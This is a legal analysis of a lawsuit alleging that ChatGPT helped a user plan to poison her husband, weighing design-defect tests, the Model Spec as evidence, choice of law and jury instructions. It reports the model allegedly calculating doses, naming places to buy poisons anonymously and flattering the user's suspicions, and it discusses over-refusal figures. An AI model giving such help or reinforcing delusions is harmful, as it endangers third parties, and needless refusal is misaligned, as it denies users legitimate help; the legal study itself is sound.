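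Jurors judge the product with hindsight, and the manufacturer's care is no defense. OpenAI therefore could not defeat a design claim just by showing that it had withdrawn the flattering update in April 2025.

### What ordinary users expect

The consumer expectations test appeals to plaintiffs because the manufacturer cannot answer it with expert testimony on the design's risks and benefits. A jury applying it to ChatGPT would not hear OpenAI's evidence about the people a stricter chatbot would inconvenience. The California Supreme Court has therefore restricted the test.

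In January 1984 a skidding car hit Terri Soule's Camaro near its left front wheel. The wheel broke loose and smashed the floor upward, and she broke both ankles. General Motors blamed the force of the crash. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), Justice Baxter held that the jury should not have been instructed on consumer expectations, because ordinary drivers have no idea how a car's frame should behave in a collision at a disputed speed and angle. He still upheld her $1.65 million award, because the lawyers had argued the case over the design's risks and benefits. He kept the consumer expectations test for failures that people can judge from common experience, such as a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight.

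Gates can argue that a chatbot that writes a murder plan, like the exploding car, fails to meet ordinary users' expectations of safety. He could quote *Akers v. Kelly Co.* (1985), in which a loading-dock plate suddenly flew apart and injured a worker. The court thought a juror with no experience of such equipment might still conclude, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that."

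OpenAI's best recent authority is the California Court of Appeal's *Mallory Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026). Harcourt left her key fob in her Tesla with the doors open, and her two-year-old climbed in, put the car in gear and drove it into her. She argued that people expect a toddler to be unable to drive a car. The court replied that this "may be true" but was not enough, since almost every injury is unexpected. It said drivers share no minimum safety assumptions about such an unusual misuse. Harcourt had given up the risk-benefit test before trial, so she lost the whole case.

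A wife who says she is asking about poison because she fears it is also an unusual user, and people may disagree about what ChatGPT should tell her. But ChatGPT's refusals are more familiar than the Tesla's safety systems. Anyone who has used the chatbot for long has probably seen it decline a request, and Gates can compare those refusals to the grab bar in *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982). In that case, a bus passenger was thrown from her seat on a sharp turn, and the court held that jurors did not need expert testimony to conclude that a passenger should have something to hold.

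Whether Gates can use the consumer-expectations test therefore depends on the transcripts. If they contain the "personalized plan" that Law360 describes, he has a good argument that ordinary users would see it as an obvious failure. The general answers about a plant are much less likely to qualify. Sycophancy probably doesn't qualify either, because few users have a settled view of how much a chatbot can flatter them before it becomes unsafe. *Harcourt* gives Gates a strong reason to keep the risk-benefit test in his case whatever the transcripts show.

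### Risks, benefits and the safer alternative

For the risk-benefit test, Gates has to identify the part of the design that hurt him. In its account of another user's case, Tech Justice Law Project lists GPT-4o's memory of past conversations, its mirroring of users' emotions, its follow-up questions and its flattery. In Gates's case, flattery may have strengthened Cheryl Gates's suspicions, but it did not supply facts about poison. Memory could have made the help more personal, although information about the failing marriage should also have made the model's responses more cautious.

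The most direct target for a design defect claim is the threshold at which the model refused requests. According to the radio station 102.5 The Lake, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT calculated doses and named shops in Charlotte where she could buy dangerous substances anonymously. A safer design could have withheld that kind of help without avoiding the whole subject of poison.

#### How likely was the harm?

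The possible harm was death, so the parties will argue mostly about how likely it was. Tom's Guide counted the Gates case as the tenth homicide that ChatGPT had been accused of abetting in less than two years, although Gates survived. OpenAI can point out that these are accusations, and that hundreds of millions of people use the product, so the chance that any one conversation contributes to a killing is tiny.

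That doesn't decide the question, because the benefit of the particular design choice may be tiny too. The jury would weigh the danger of answering questions about getting away with poisoning against the value of answering them. ChatGPT's usefulness for homework is relevant only if a safer design would reduce it.

#### Was a safer design available?

California's standard jury instruction on the risk-benefit test refers to an alternative design that was feasible when the company made the product. Fortune reported that OpenAI described GPT-5 as less sycophantic than GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-5 between the two suspected poisonings, too late to have prevented the first, in July.

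For July, Gates could point to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released in April. It later scored higher than GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests of compliance with the Model Spec. OpenAI can respond that o3 was slower and more expensive to run, and that a better average score does not prove it would have refused these questions. Gates's experts would need to test o3 on the actual conversations, or show that OpenAI could have added a filter to GPT-4o that would have caught them.

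He can also cite improvements that OpenAI made after the summer, because *Ault* allows such evidence in strict liability claims. They would help prove that a safer design was possible, though OpenAI could argue that it did not yet know how to build one.

#### The cost of refusing too often

A model that refuses dangerous requests more often usually refuses innocent ones more often too. In a 2023 test called XSTest, Paul Röttger and colleagues gave models safe questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. There appear to be no public figures for how often GPT-4o wrongly refused questions about poison, and OpenAI would have to supply some if it relied on this drawback.

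Suppose that 100,000 people a month ask a chatbot whether an autopsy would detect a poison, and that ten of them plan to use one. A blanket refusal would hinder ten dangerous people and disappoint 99,990 others. Jurors might still prefer the refusal if most of those others were only curious, but they would want to know who the rest were:

- A novelist needs a plausible plot. The model can help with the detective, the motive and an invented poison without giving instructions that would work.
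- A nurse may need to know at once which dose of a drug is toxic. Refusing her could injure a patient, so this is the strongest objection to a ban on the whole subject.
- A frightened spouse needs to recognize the symptoms, preserve evidence and get help. She has much less need to know how her husband could avoid detection.

A ban on discussing dangerous doses would therefore have major drawbacks, while a rule against explaining how to hide a killing would have fairly minor ones. Gates should propose the narrower rule. It would not cover everything he complains of, such as dosage calculations, which a nurse might also request. To challenge the answers to such requests, he would have to show that the rest of the conversation should have led the model to treat them as suspicious.

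The Model Spec helps him here because OpenAI had already considered novelists, researchers and worried shopkeepers when it told its models to give neutral facts but withhold actionable detail. The company would struggle to argue that this balance made ChatGPT too useless to sell. It can more plausibly say that it agreed with the balance but had not found a reliable way to make GPT-4o keep to it. The dispute would then return to feasibility.

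#### What other companies did

OpenAI may want to tell the jury that rival chatbots were no safer. The California Supreme Court considered this kind of evidence in a suit by William Jae Kim, who lost control of his Toyota Tundra and went off an embankment. He and his wife said the pickup should have come with vehicle stability control, a system that helps prevent skids. Toyota showed the jury that no manufacturer then made it standard on pickups, and the jury found for Toyota.

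In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp.*, Justice Kruger (2018) upheld the verdict but limited the use of evidence about industry custom and practice. Under the opinion, as quoted in Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast* (2018), a company cannot use industry practice to show that it "acted reasonably", because a product can have the same safety features as its competitors and still be defective. Horvitz & Levy, a law firm that filed a brief in the case, writes in *Supreme Court allows limited defense use of custom-and-practice evidence* (2018) that the evidence is admissible on whether the product was as safe as it should have been, given the feasibility and cost of alternatives.

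OpenAI could therefore offer its rivals' failures as evidence that sycophancy is hard to remove, but those failures would not excuse its own. Gates could offer rivals' successes as evidence that a safer design was practical. OpenAI would struggle to prove otherwise if a competing model available in July 2025 reliably refused to answer the same questions and remained useful to nurses.

### Is the Model Spec the intended design?

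A manufacturing defect claim would let Gates avoid this weighing. He would need to show that the product differed from what Tobriner called "the manufacturer's intended result". Tobriner's example was the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes without explanation. The bottler is liable even if its factory is excellent and a better bottle would be extremely expensive to make.

Gates would argue that OpenAI published its intended result in the Model Spec, that ChatGPT produced something else, and that the difference injured him. It isn't certain that he has pleaded such a manufacturing claim, and other plaintiffs have avoided it. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) includes design and warning claims but no manufacturing claim. For Jacob Irwin, another ChatGPT user, Tech Justice Law Project (2025) complained of "avoidable, design-based harms". Plaintiffs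 who say that OpenAI deliberately built a flattering product have little reason to argue that the flattery was unintended.

The theory has some support. The Florida Attorney General, who is also suing OpenAI, alleges that its "Model Specifications" set the "policies and requirements" for developing and deploying ChatGPT. This is another litigant's allegation, but it describes the document as setting requirements, which are closer to a specification than aspirations are.

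#### Answers vary by chance

ChatGPT's output is partly random, so the same question can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. OpenAI can argue that this variation is part of the design and that no single answer is a faulty "unit". Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, a legal scholar, similarly argued in 2019 that self-learning algorithms work with probabilities and so will sometimes cause harm even when nothing is wrong with them. She doubted that product liability suits such systems.

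The example of the exploding bottle answers part of this well. Bottlers also know that a small share of their bottles will fail, and they are liable for those failures whether or not the rate was acceptable. A manufacturing defect is usually a random departure from the intended result.

Rerunning the original conversation could help decide which kind of defect this was. If OpenAI ran it through the same version of GPT-4o a hundred times and the model refused in 95 of them, the answer Cheryl Gates received would look like a manufacturing defect. If the model answered in 95, its general tendency to answer would look more like a design defect. Even then, Gates could argue that the defect was in manufacturing, because a factory whose saw cuts every notch too deep has made a whole batch of ladders that depart from the design drawing.

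#### An aim is not a blueprint

OpenAI's better objection is that it doesn't build GPT-4o from the Model Spec the way a factory builds a ladder from a drawing. Engineers choose the training data, the scoring and the model's structure, and the model's behavior results from training. On this view, those choices are the design, and a model trained according to them has no manufacturing defect, even if its behavior is disappointing.

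Writing about self-driving cars in 2017, Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued that manufacturers should be strictly liable when a programming error makes the system malfunction, but that the ordinary rules for design defects should apply to how they chose to build a working system. Either side could use this distinction. Gates would call the poison answers a malfunction, while OpenAI would say GPT-4o's software was running correctly and the dispute is about how the company trained it.

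Tobriner also wrote that comparing a product with the manufacturer's plans cannot reveal a design defect, since the plans share the flaw. That favors Gates if the Model Spec counts as the plan, because OpenAI's written rule against detailed help with violence was sound and the product allegedly failed to follow it. But Gates would have difficulty persuading a judge that a description of good behavior is a plan. *Barker* used the phrase "intended result", which is broader than "blueprint", but the court was thinking of assembly lines.

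#### OpenAI said its models fall short

OpenAI wrote in the Model Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document, so it can argue that it never intended GPT-4o to comply every time. But a manufacturer can expect failures without intending them. If a ladder company admitted that some of its rungs would be cracked, it would still have intended to make sound ones. Under *Greenman*, manufacturers cannot escape strict liability through a disclaimer.

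The admission is a stronger argument against treating minor departures as defects. OpenAI's rules cover tone and formatting as well as poison, so if every departure were a defect, almost every conversation might contain one. The causation requirement rules out most of these cases, because a badly formatted answer rarely injures anyone. But if well-meant advice broke a rule, as the CPR instructions in the *SpecEval* audit did, and then injured someone, OpenAI could still be liable without fault.

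The theory could also lead companies to publish less. Keeping a developer's rules secret would make such claims harder to bring but not impossible, since a plaintiff could demand its instructions to trainers in discovery, and those could also reveal its intended result. A judge who worried about this could let Gates use the Model Spec under the risk-benefit test but reject it as the definition of a defect. That seems more likely, because the risk-benefit test was made for disputes about trade-offs and doesn't require the court to decide what a language model's blueprint is.

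### A warning to whom?

A failure-to-warn claim is hard to connect to the poisoning because OpenAI would ordinarily warn the user, who in this case was the person allegedly planning the crime. Telling her that ChatGPT might provide dangerous information would not have protected her husband and might even have encouraged her.

Manufacturers also don't have to warn users about dangers the users should already know about. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to an air-conditioning technician who said nobody had warned him that servicing the equipment could create a toxic gas. The court held that trained technicians could be expected to know this. Anyone who asks for a fatal dose likewise knows it is dangerous.

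Gates has a better claim about a less obvious risk. Users may not realize that a chatbot gets only one spouse's account of a marriage and tends to agree with it. ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes is mainly about accuracy, and a person is unlikely to read it as a warning that the chatbot may strengthen an unfounded suspicion. A plain warning about this, early in the conversations about the marriage, might have made Cheryl Gates take its sympathetic replies less seriously. But Gates would have to prove that the warning probably would have made a difference, and he describes her beliefs as delusions, which people rarely give up because of a notice on a screen.

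A warning could have kept James Gates from drinking anything suspicious, but OpenAI could have warned him only if it had noticed the chats and identified him. That would have been an alert about a dangerous person rather than a product label. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), another alleged victim who was not the user claims both failure to warn and negligent entrustment, the theory that OpenAI should not have let a dangerous person keep using ChatGPT. That theory fits Gates's situation better than a claim about a missing label.

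### California or North Carolina law

This analysis assumes that California's product law applies. Gates lives in North Carolina and says he was poisoned there. Section 99B-1.1 of that state's General Statutes bars strict liability in tort in product liability actions. If that statute governs, he cannot use either *Barker* test or bring a manufacturing defect claim that does not depend on negligence.

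Suing in San Francisco does not guarantee that California law will apply. California judges choose between states' laws with a three-step test, which the law firm Perkins Coie calls the "governmental interest" or "comparative impairment" test. The judge first checks whether the two states' laws differ on the particular issue. If they do, the judge considers whether each state has a real interest in having its own law apply. If both do, the judge applies the law of the state whose interest would be harmed more if the court did not follow that state's law.

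The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). Terry McCann was exposed to asbestos in Oklahoma in 1957, while workers were installing it on a boiler made by Foster Wheeler. He later moved to California and developed mesothelioma, a cancer, in 2005. His suit was on time under California law, but an Oklahoma statute could bar it. The court held that Oklahoma's statute governed because failing to apply it would impair Oklahoma's interest more than applying it would impair California's.

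OpenAI can cite *McCann* to argue that the place of the injury matters a great deal, and that a company can rely on the law of a state where it isn't based. Foster Wheeler was not an Oklahoma company, but it could rely on Oklahoma's law. The law firm Gordon & Rees explained that courts presume business-friendly laws also protect businesses from elsewhere. North Carolina's rule could therefore protect a company in San Francisco.

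Gates can answer that California's connection to *McCann* was weak because the plaintiff moved there long after the exposure. The defendant's conduct took place in Oklahoma, according to the legal blog Appellate Strategist. In Gates's case, OpenAI trained GPT-4o, wrote the Model Spec and chose the model's safeguards largely from its headquarters in San Francisco. If the important conduct in *Gates* is OpenAI's design work, California has a strong interest in regulating it. Applying California law would also help a North Carolina resident obtain compensation, so North Carolina's interest is mainly in limiting the burden on businesses that sell there.

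That argument is respectable, but the result is hard to predict. OpenAI's terms of use specify California law, but that doesn't settle the question because James Gates was not the customer who accepted them. OpenAI would have to raise the issue and show that the difference matters, since a California court otherwise applies its own law. The question also affects other plaintiffs in the state's courts, such as Irwin, who lives in Wisconsin.

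| Issue | California | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Either *Barker* test is enough, without proof of carelessness. | The plaintiff must prove that the manufacturer acted unreasonably. He usually also needs a safer, practical alternative that would not have substantially impaired the product. |
| Departure from the intended design | Strict liability. | The plaintiff must prove carelessness. |
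| Failure to warn | Strict liability or negligence. | The plaintiff must prove that the manufacturer acted unreasonably. |
| The plaintiff's own carelessness | Reduces the damages. | Can defeat the claim entirely. |
| Punitive damages | No fixed cap. | Generally the greater of three times the compensatory damages or $250,000. |

North Carolina's rule on the plaintiff's own carelessness would probably not hurt Gates much, because he says he did not know why he was ill until he found the note in September. The burden of proof would matter more, because under *Barker* OpenAI must justify its design once Gates proves that the design caused his injury. In North Carolina, he would have to prove that a better design was practical, using records that OpenAI holds.

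North Carolina allows some members of a buyer's family to sue a manufacturer for breach of an implied warranty, a promise of basic quality that the law adds to a sale. Gates might qualify if his wife paid for ChatGPT, but he would need to persuade a court that a chatbot subscription is a sale of goods. His negligence claims would be safer.

California judges decide which state's law applies separately for each issue, so the court could apply North Carolina's ban on strict liability and still use California law for another question, such as punitive damages. If it applied the ban, the argument that the Model Spec is ChatGPT's intended design would be much less useful to Gates, who would have to use the document to prove that OpenAI was careless.

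## Dillenbeck v. Los Angeles and Wal-Mart v. Wright: when a company's own rules count against it

A company's own safety rules can help a jury decide what a reasonably careful company would have done. California courts let plaintiffs use such rules as evidence but don't treat them as law. The clearest explanation comes from Dillenbeck v. Los Angeles, a suit over a car crash.

### The police training bulletins

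On a rainy afternoon in January 1962, Officer Abraham Weber was driving to a suspected bank robbery along Wilshire Boulevard in Los Angeles, with his lights and siren on. At Hobart Avenue he collided with Arthur Dillenbeck, who died two days later. Witnesses testified that Dillenbeck had a green light. Weber hadn't noticed the light, and a large building partly blocked his view of the side street. He said he was driving at a steady 30 miles per hour, but several eyewitnesses estimated his speed at between 40 and 60.

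Dillenbeck's wife and son sued the city and wanted the jury to see the police department's training bulletins on emergency driving. The department had advised officers that they were seldom justified in exceeding the speed limit, and that they should slow to about 15 miles per hour when driving against a signal through a blind intersection. The trial judge excluded the bulletins, and the jury found for the city by ten votes to two.

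The California Supreme Court reversed. Tobriner (1968), in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles*, reasoned that an employer's safety rules reflect "an informed judgment" about which precautions are feasible without unduly frustrating its work. Jurors applying the vague standard of due care can learn from how an experienced police department balanced speed against safety. He added that an employee who breaks the employer's safety rule may have been careless simply because he disobeyed it.

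The city had argued that the bulletins were informative, not rules. Two dissenting justices agreed, pointing out that the bulletins were illustrated lessons from 1949. Tobriner thought the label was unimportant and asked whether the document showed specifically how the employer had balanced efficiency against public safety. A guideline can pass that test even if it leaves room for discretion, but not if it is so general that it merely tells people to be careful, because then it doesn't help the jury.

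OpenAI will probably argue, as the city did, that the Model Spec is only guidance. That argument should fail for the rule on information hazards, which balances usefulness against safety by allowing neutral facts and forbidding actionable steps. This rule is less exact than "15 miles per hour", but it is about as exact as a railway rule the court had already accepted, which required drivers to slow down "a sufficient distance" before a crossing. An instruction to be empathetic might be too general, though.

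Tobriner left the city a good argument for the new trial. It could tell the jury that it had written a rule out of an "excess of caution" and never thought that ordinary care required it. His example was a bulletin advising officers to assume that all other motorists were partially deaf. OpenAI can make the same argument about some of its rules, but it would struggle to persuade jurors that telling its models to withhold advice on getting away with violence was overcautious.

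The comparison between Weber and ChatGPT is limited because Weber could have read the bulletin and chosen to slow down, whereas GPT-4o is not a person and cannot be careless in the legal sense. In 2024, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, similarly described AI systems as risky agents without intentions and argued that the law should judge the people and companies behind them by objective standards. Gates therefore has to point to something careless that OpenAI's staff did, such as releasing the model without testing it on questions about poisoning or leaving it on the market after it failed such a test. A bad answer may suggest that someone made a careless decision, but Gates needs OpenAI's internal records to identify that decision.

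The court soon applied *Dillenbeck* to rules about violence. In *Grudt v. City of Los Angeles* (1970), quoted by the legal research service Alexi, it held that a trial judge should not have struck out a police firearms manual. The manual allowed officers to use deadly force only to save someone from death or serious injury.

### The Wal-Mart store manual

Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart in Carmel, Indiana. Both sides agreed that the jury could see the store's manual, in which Wal-Mart told employees to clean up spills immediately, never leave them unattended and use safety cones. They disagreed about whether the manual applied outdoors. The jury set her damages at $600,000, which was reduced to $420,000 because she was 30% at fault.

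Wal-Mart appealed over one jury instruction. The instruction's first paragraph allowed jurors to consider violations of the manual along with all the other evidence, and Wal-Mart did not challenge that on appeal. In the second paragraph, the court told jurors that violations helped to show what Wal-Mart itself regarded as ordinary care. Wal-Mart's lawyer had objected at trial that a company can set itself standards higher than ordinary care.

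The Indiana Supreme Court unanimously ordered a new trial. Boehm (2002), in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright*, found two mistakes in the second paragraph of the jury instruction. It assumed that Wal-Mart's rules required only what the company considered ordinary care, when a shop may want clean floors to attract customers or protect its merchandise. It also made Wal-Mart's opinion matter, although the legal standard is objective. Under that standard, a company can be negligent even if it sincerely believes it is being careful, and it is not negligent merely because it breaks its own rules when they demand more than the law does.

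Boehm might have excused the error if the manual had been a minor part of the trial, but Wright's lawyer relied on it from jury selection to closing argument. During jury selection, a prospective juror agreed that breaking her own employer's rules would mean falling below what the employer thought reasonable.

Gates's lawyers could make the same mistake with a list of Model Spec rules that ChatGPT allegedly broke. An Indiana appeals court criticized a similar list in a suit over a medical emergency at an elementary school. According to Case Clips (2010), a digest of Indiana decisions, the jury needed to find only one item proved, so it could have held the school negligent just for not forming a first aid team. Gates needs to connect each broken rule to what a careful developer would have done.

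Although the two cases came out differently, Tobriner and Boehm both accepted that jurors may see a company's rules, and both denied that the rules set the legal standard. Tobriner treated a safety rule as an implied admission about what due care requires, which the employer could explain away. Boehm objected to a judge telling jurors to treat it that way. In California, then, Gates's lawyer can ask jurors in closing argument to treat OpenAI's rules as an implied admission, but the judge would be wise to leave that out of the instructions.

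Other states limit such evidence more strictly. Boehm cited a New York decision, *Sherman v. Robinson* (1992), under which breaking a rule that demands more than reasonable care is not evidence of negligence at all. A judge in San Francisco has to follow *Dillenbeck* and can consider the Indiana and New York decisions without being bound by them.

### The Highway Patrol manual

In August 1996 Officer Richard Hedgecock stopped a speeding Toyota in the center median of a San Diego County highway. A pickup drifted out of the fast lane and hit the parked car, seriously injuring a man and three girls. Under the California Highway Patrol's safety manual, officers were supposed to have drivers stop on the right shoulder. The trial judge nevertheless granted the Patrol summary judgment.

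The California Supreme Court disagreed. George (2001), in *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol*, explained that jurors could consider the manual but that it did not establish the standard of care, which remained that of a reasonably prudent person. In the Patrol's favor, the median was wider than the shoulder at that point, the weather was good, and another officer testified that "should" in the manual left the choice to the officer on the scene. George thought a jury could reasonably find for either side, so the judge could not end the case without a trial.

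*Lugtu* shows that the Model Spec could help Gates reach a jury, though it is unlikely to win him the case. The injured passengers also had an expert, a former Patrol officer who had been responsible for more than 2,000 accident investigations, to explain why stopping in the median was more dangerous. Besides the Model Spec, Gates will need someone who can explain how a careful developer would have prevented the answers his wife allegedly received.

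The Patrol wrote the manual mainly to protect its own officers, according to the foreword, but the passengers could still use it as evidence. OpenAI therefore cannot keep a rule out of evidence just by showing that it wrote the rule with its users in mind rather than their spouses.

### Why a private rule is not a statute

A plaintiff would much prefer to prove that the defendant broke a law, because under California's doctrine of negligence per se, courts then presume that the defendant was careless. Casemine's *Cal. Evidence Code § 669* (2016) gives four conditions for this presumption. The defendant must have violated a statute, ordinance or regulation of a public entity, and the violation must have caused the injury. The injury must be of the kind the law was meant to prevent, and the injured person must belong to the group it was meant to protect. A typical example is a driver who runs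 a red light and hits a pedestrian.

The doctrine exists because a legislature has already decided how people should behave. Even then, the legislature's standard applies in a civil suit "only because the court accepts it", according to Justia's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se*. OpenAI has no comparable authority. It writes the Model Spec for its own purposes and can change it at any time. If the document had the force of a statute, OpenAI could delete a sentence and thereby lower the standard of care for everyone its models might injure.

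California withholds the presumption even from most government manuals. Section 669.1 of the Evidence Code, which George relied on in *Lugtu*, denies it to a public agency's rules for its employees unless the agency has formally adopted them as law. Rules that haven't been adopted this way are still admissible as ordinary evidence. A private company's rules don't qualify for the presumption even before section 669.1 is considered, because no public entity made them.

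Legislators could give developers' rules more legal force. SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. But the law took effect in January 2026 and concerns disasters much larger than a poisoning in one household, so it does little to help Gates.

### Four things the Model Spec could prove

Gates can use the Model Spec to prove four different things, and it is much better evidence for some of them than for others.

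#### That OpenAI foresaw the risk

The Model Spec is strongest as evidence that OpenAI knew about the problem, because both the February and April 2025 texts discuss requests for help with violence. This argument works even if jurors think the rules were too strict or that OpenAI wrote them for public relations, because they only need to accept that the company knew the problem existed.

Gates still has to show that OpenAI responded unreasonably to what it foresaw. Foresight alone is not negligence, since every knife manufacturer can foresee that someone may be stabbed with its knives.

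#### That OpenAI knew its models fell short

OpenAI acknowledged in the April 2025 text that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec. That is strong proof that OpenAI knew of the problem in general terms. It also affects the standard of care, because Tobriner held that jurors should judge someone with special knowledge against a reasonable person who knows the same things. Weber's training could therefore count against him, and so could OpenAI's knowledge of GPT-4o. Jurors would ask what a reasonable company would have done if it knew that its model sometimes broke the company's safety rules.

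The admission is weak evidence because it covers formatting as well as poison. GPT-4o's overall compliance score, which OpenAI published in 2026, doesn't solve this problem. If discovery produced a test from before July 2025 in which GPT-4o gave detailed help with violence, the general admission would become much more damaging.

#### What reasonable care required

This is the use that *Dillenbeck* approved most directly, and the strength of the evidence depends on which rule Gates cites and what ChatGPT answered. If ChatGPT explained how to hide a poison, Gates can point to a fairly specific rule that OpenAI chose after considering novelists, researchers and other innocent users. The rule against sycophancy is weaker evidence. OpenAI made it a default that users could change, and may have adopted it mainly because flattery makes a chatbot less useful, much as the shop in Boehm's example mops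 its floors to look neat.

#### That a precaution was feasible

The Model Spec is weakest as evidence of feasibility, which was central to Tobriner's reasoning. Any police driver can slow to 15 miles per hour, but OpenAI can write that a model should refuse a request without knowing how to make it refuse every time.

The Model Spec is good evidence for one of the two parts of feasibility: OpenAI thought ChatGPT would remain useful if it withheld actionable help with violence. The other part is technical. Gates would need the same kind of expert evidence as for the risk-benefit test to show that OpenAI's engineers could reliably produce that behavior in July 2025.

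### How the document gets into evidence

OpenAI could object that the Model Spec is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. The objection would probably fail, because section 1220 of the Evidence Code allows a party's own statements to be used against it. Tobriner applied that section to the police bulletins. Proving that the document is genuine should be easy, since OpenAI publishes dated versions.

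Gates does not need the exception when it doesn't matter whether a passage is true, such as when he uses it only to show that OpenAI had considered the risk of violence.

A harder question is whose statement the Model Spec is, because OpenAI consists of several legal entities. Allan Brooks, a plaintiff in one of the coordinated cases, alleges in his *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) that the nonprofit parent, OpenAI, Inc., was responsible for publishing the "Model Specifications". If a different entity ran ChatGPT, it could object that the parent's words are not its own. Gates could answer that the operating company authorized the document or adopted it by training models on it, since the Evidence Code also allows statements that a party authorized or adopted. Altman has a better objection, because Gates would have to show that Altman personally approved or adopted the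 text.

Section 1220 covers a party's statements only when they are offered against that party, so OpenAI cannot use it to offer its own Model Spec as proof that ChatGPT was safe. But if Gates shows the jury part of the Spec, section 356 lets OpenAI introduce the rest of it on the same subject. If he reads the jury the rule on information hazards, they will probably also hear the rule that told ChatGPT to assume good intentions.

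### Revisions after the alleged poisoning

Gates can use the April 2025 version freely because OpenAI published it before either suspected poisoning. Section 1151 of the Evidence Code limits the use of the September and October versions, because it bars evidence of later precautions as proof of negligence.

Section 1151 could also limit how Gates uses the evidence about GPT-5, which OpenAI made the default model between the suspected poisonings in July and August. If switching to a less sycophantic model counts as a precaution, Gates cannot use the switch to prove negligence in July, but the section would not stop him from using it for August.

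The exception for strict liability comes from *Ault v. International Harvester*, in which the plaintiff blamed an accident on the aluminum gear box of a Scout vehicle. The manufacturer switched to malleable iron three years after the accident, and the California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the change. The court reasoned that a company making thousands of vehicles would not leave a defect in place and risk many more lawsuits just to keep one improvement out of evidence. That reasoning seems even stronger for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

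If negligence and strict liability claims go to the same jury, the judge would tell jurors to consider the October text only when deciding whether ChatGPT was defective. Jurors may find that difficult, so OpenAI has a good reason to attack the strict liability claims early. If the court decides that ChatGPT is a service, or applies North Carolina's ban on strict liability, Gates also loses the benefit of *Ault*. He could then use the later versions only for another purpose, such as contradicting an OpenAI witness who testified that the company could not have written a better rule.

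OpenAI might also have difficulty deciding how to describe the October text. New wording does not make a chatbot safer until the company trains a model on it, so calling the text a precaution implies that the wording affects what ChatGPT does. But if OpenAI plays down that connection, it weakens its argument for keeping the text out of evidence.

### What other developers did

A company's rules show how one organization balanced safety against its other aims, while custom, the usual practice in an industry, shows how many did. Tobriner considered a broken safety rule even more persuasive than a departure from custom, because the employee has also disobeyed an explicit instruction.

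In the classic case on custom, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. According to Petersen, in *The T.J. Hooper*, four other tugs nearby did, and they heard the storm warnings and anchored safely. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand (1932), in *The T. J. Hooper*, held the owner liable. Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* collects extracts from later courts, which have often quoted Hand's remark that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

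California follows the same principle. An older jury instruction, reproduced in a decision on Justia, described custom as relevant but "not necessarily controlling". Under the current one, CACI No. 413, jurors also consider whether the custom itself is reasonable. In a negligence claim, OpenAI can therefore tell the jury that its rivals' chatbots gave similar answers, but the jury may decide that the whole industry was careless.

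Gates may want to argue that developers already had a custom of refusing such requests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had written rules for their models by 2025, which let Ahmed and colleagues test models against them. But three companies are weak evidence of an industry custom, and their rules differ. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a short list of absolute prohibitions and otherwise relies mostly on explanation and judgment. It encourages the model to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message. OpenAI's April 2025 Model Spec relies more on ranked rules.

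The two companies would probably agree that a chatbot should not help someone hide a poisoning. But a published rule is evidence of what a company aims to do, and custom depends on what companies actually do. The captains in *The T. J. Hooper* who escaped the storm did so because they had working radios, not because their employers had a written policy on them. To prove a custom, Gates would need to show how other chatbots actually answered questions like his wife's in the summer of 2025.

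The date is also a problem, because Anthropic published its 2026 constitution about six months after the first suspected poisoning, and AI companies changed their methods considerably in that time. An expert could testify that the document recorded what developers were already doing, and could point to the shorter constitution that Anthropic published in 2023. But Anthropic is not a defendant, so section 1220 does not apply to its statements, and the expert would need better evidence of the practice than the document alone.

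### An instruction for the jury

A California judge could avoid the mistake in *Wright* with an instruction like this:

> OpenAI published the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. You may consider the version dated April 11, 2025, along with all the other evidence, in deciding whether OpenAI used reasonable care. The Model Spec does not set the standard of care. You must decide what a reasonably careful company would have done in the same situation. A company's rules may be stricter or looser than the law requires, so whether ChatGPT's answers followed the Model Spec does not by itself prove whether OpenAI was negligent. You may consider later versions of the Model Spec only in deciding whether ChatGPT was defective, not whether OpenAI was negligent.

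The judge would omit the last paragraph if no strict liability claim reached the jury. Gates's lawyers might want to add that the rules show what OpenAI itself considered reasonable, but Ruth Ann Wright lost her verdict because of nearly the same sentence. OpenAI's lawyers might want to add that the Model Spec is only an aspiration, but that is also an argument, which they can make to the jury themselves.

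### Does this punish companies for writing good rules?

In *Lugtu*, Justice Janice Rogers Brown dissented partly because she feared the effect on public agencies. If a discretionary guideline could force a case to trial, she wrote, agencies would have "a huge incentive" to discard or sanitize their manuals, and employees would lose useful guidance. The same objection applies to AI companies. OpenAI published a long document that outsiders can read, criticize and test, which gives a plaintiff's lawyer much more to quote than they would have against a competitor that published nothing.

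Tobriner had answered an earlier version of this argument in *Dillenbeck*. He thought safety rules "almost certainly" reduce an employer's total liability because they prevent accidents, so an employer would be foolish to abandon them. He also thought the threat was small as long as the rules were only evidence and the employer could explain them. Boehm also made the second point, and he defended the distinction between evidence and legal standard because it encourages companies to follow best practices.

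Experience gives Tobriner some support. The Highway Patrol manual in *Lugtu* dated from 1991, more than twenty years after *Dillenbeck*, and was still full of specific advice. OpenAI issued new versions of the Model Spec in September and October 2025, after the Raines sued. But no jury has yet held the document against the company, so its behavior is weak evidence of what it would do after losing a trial.

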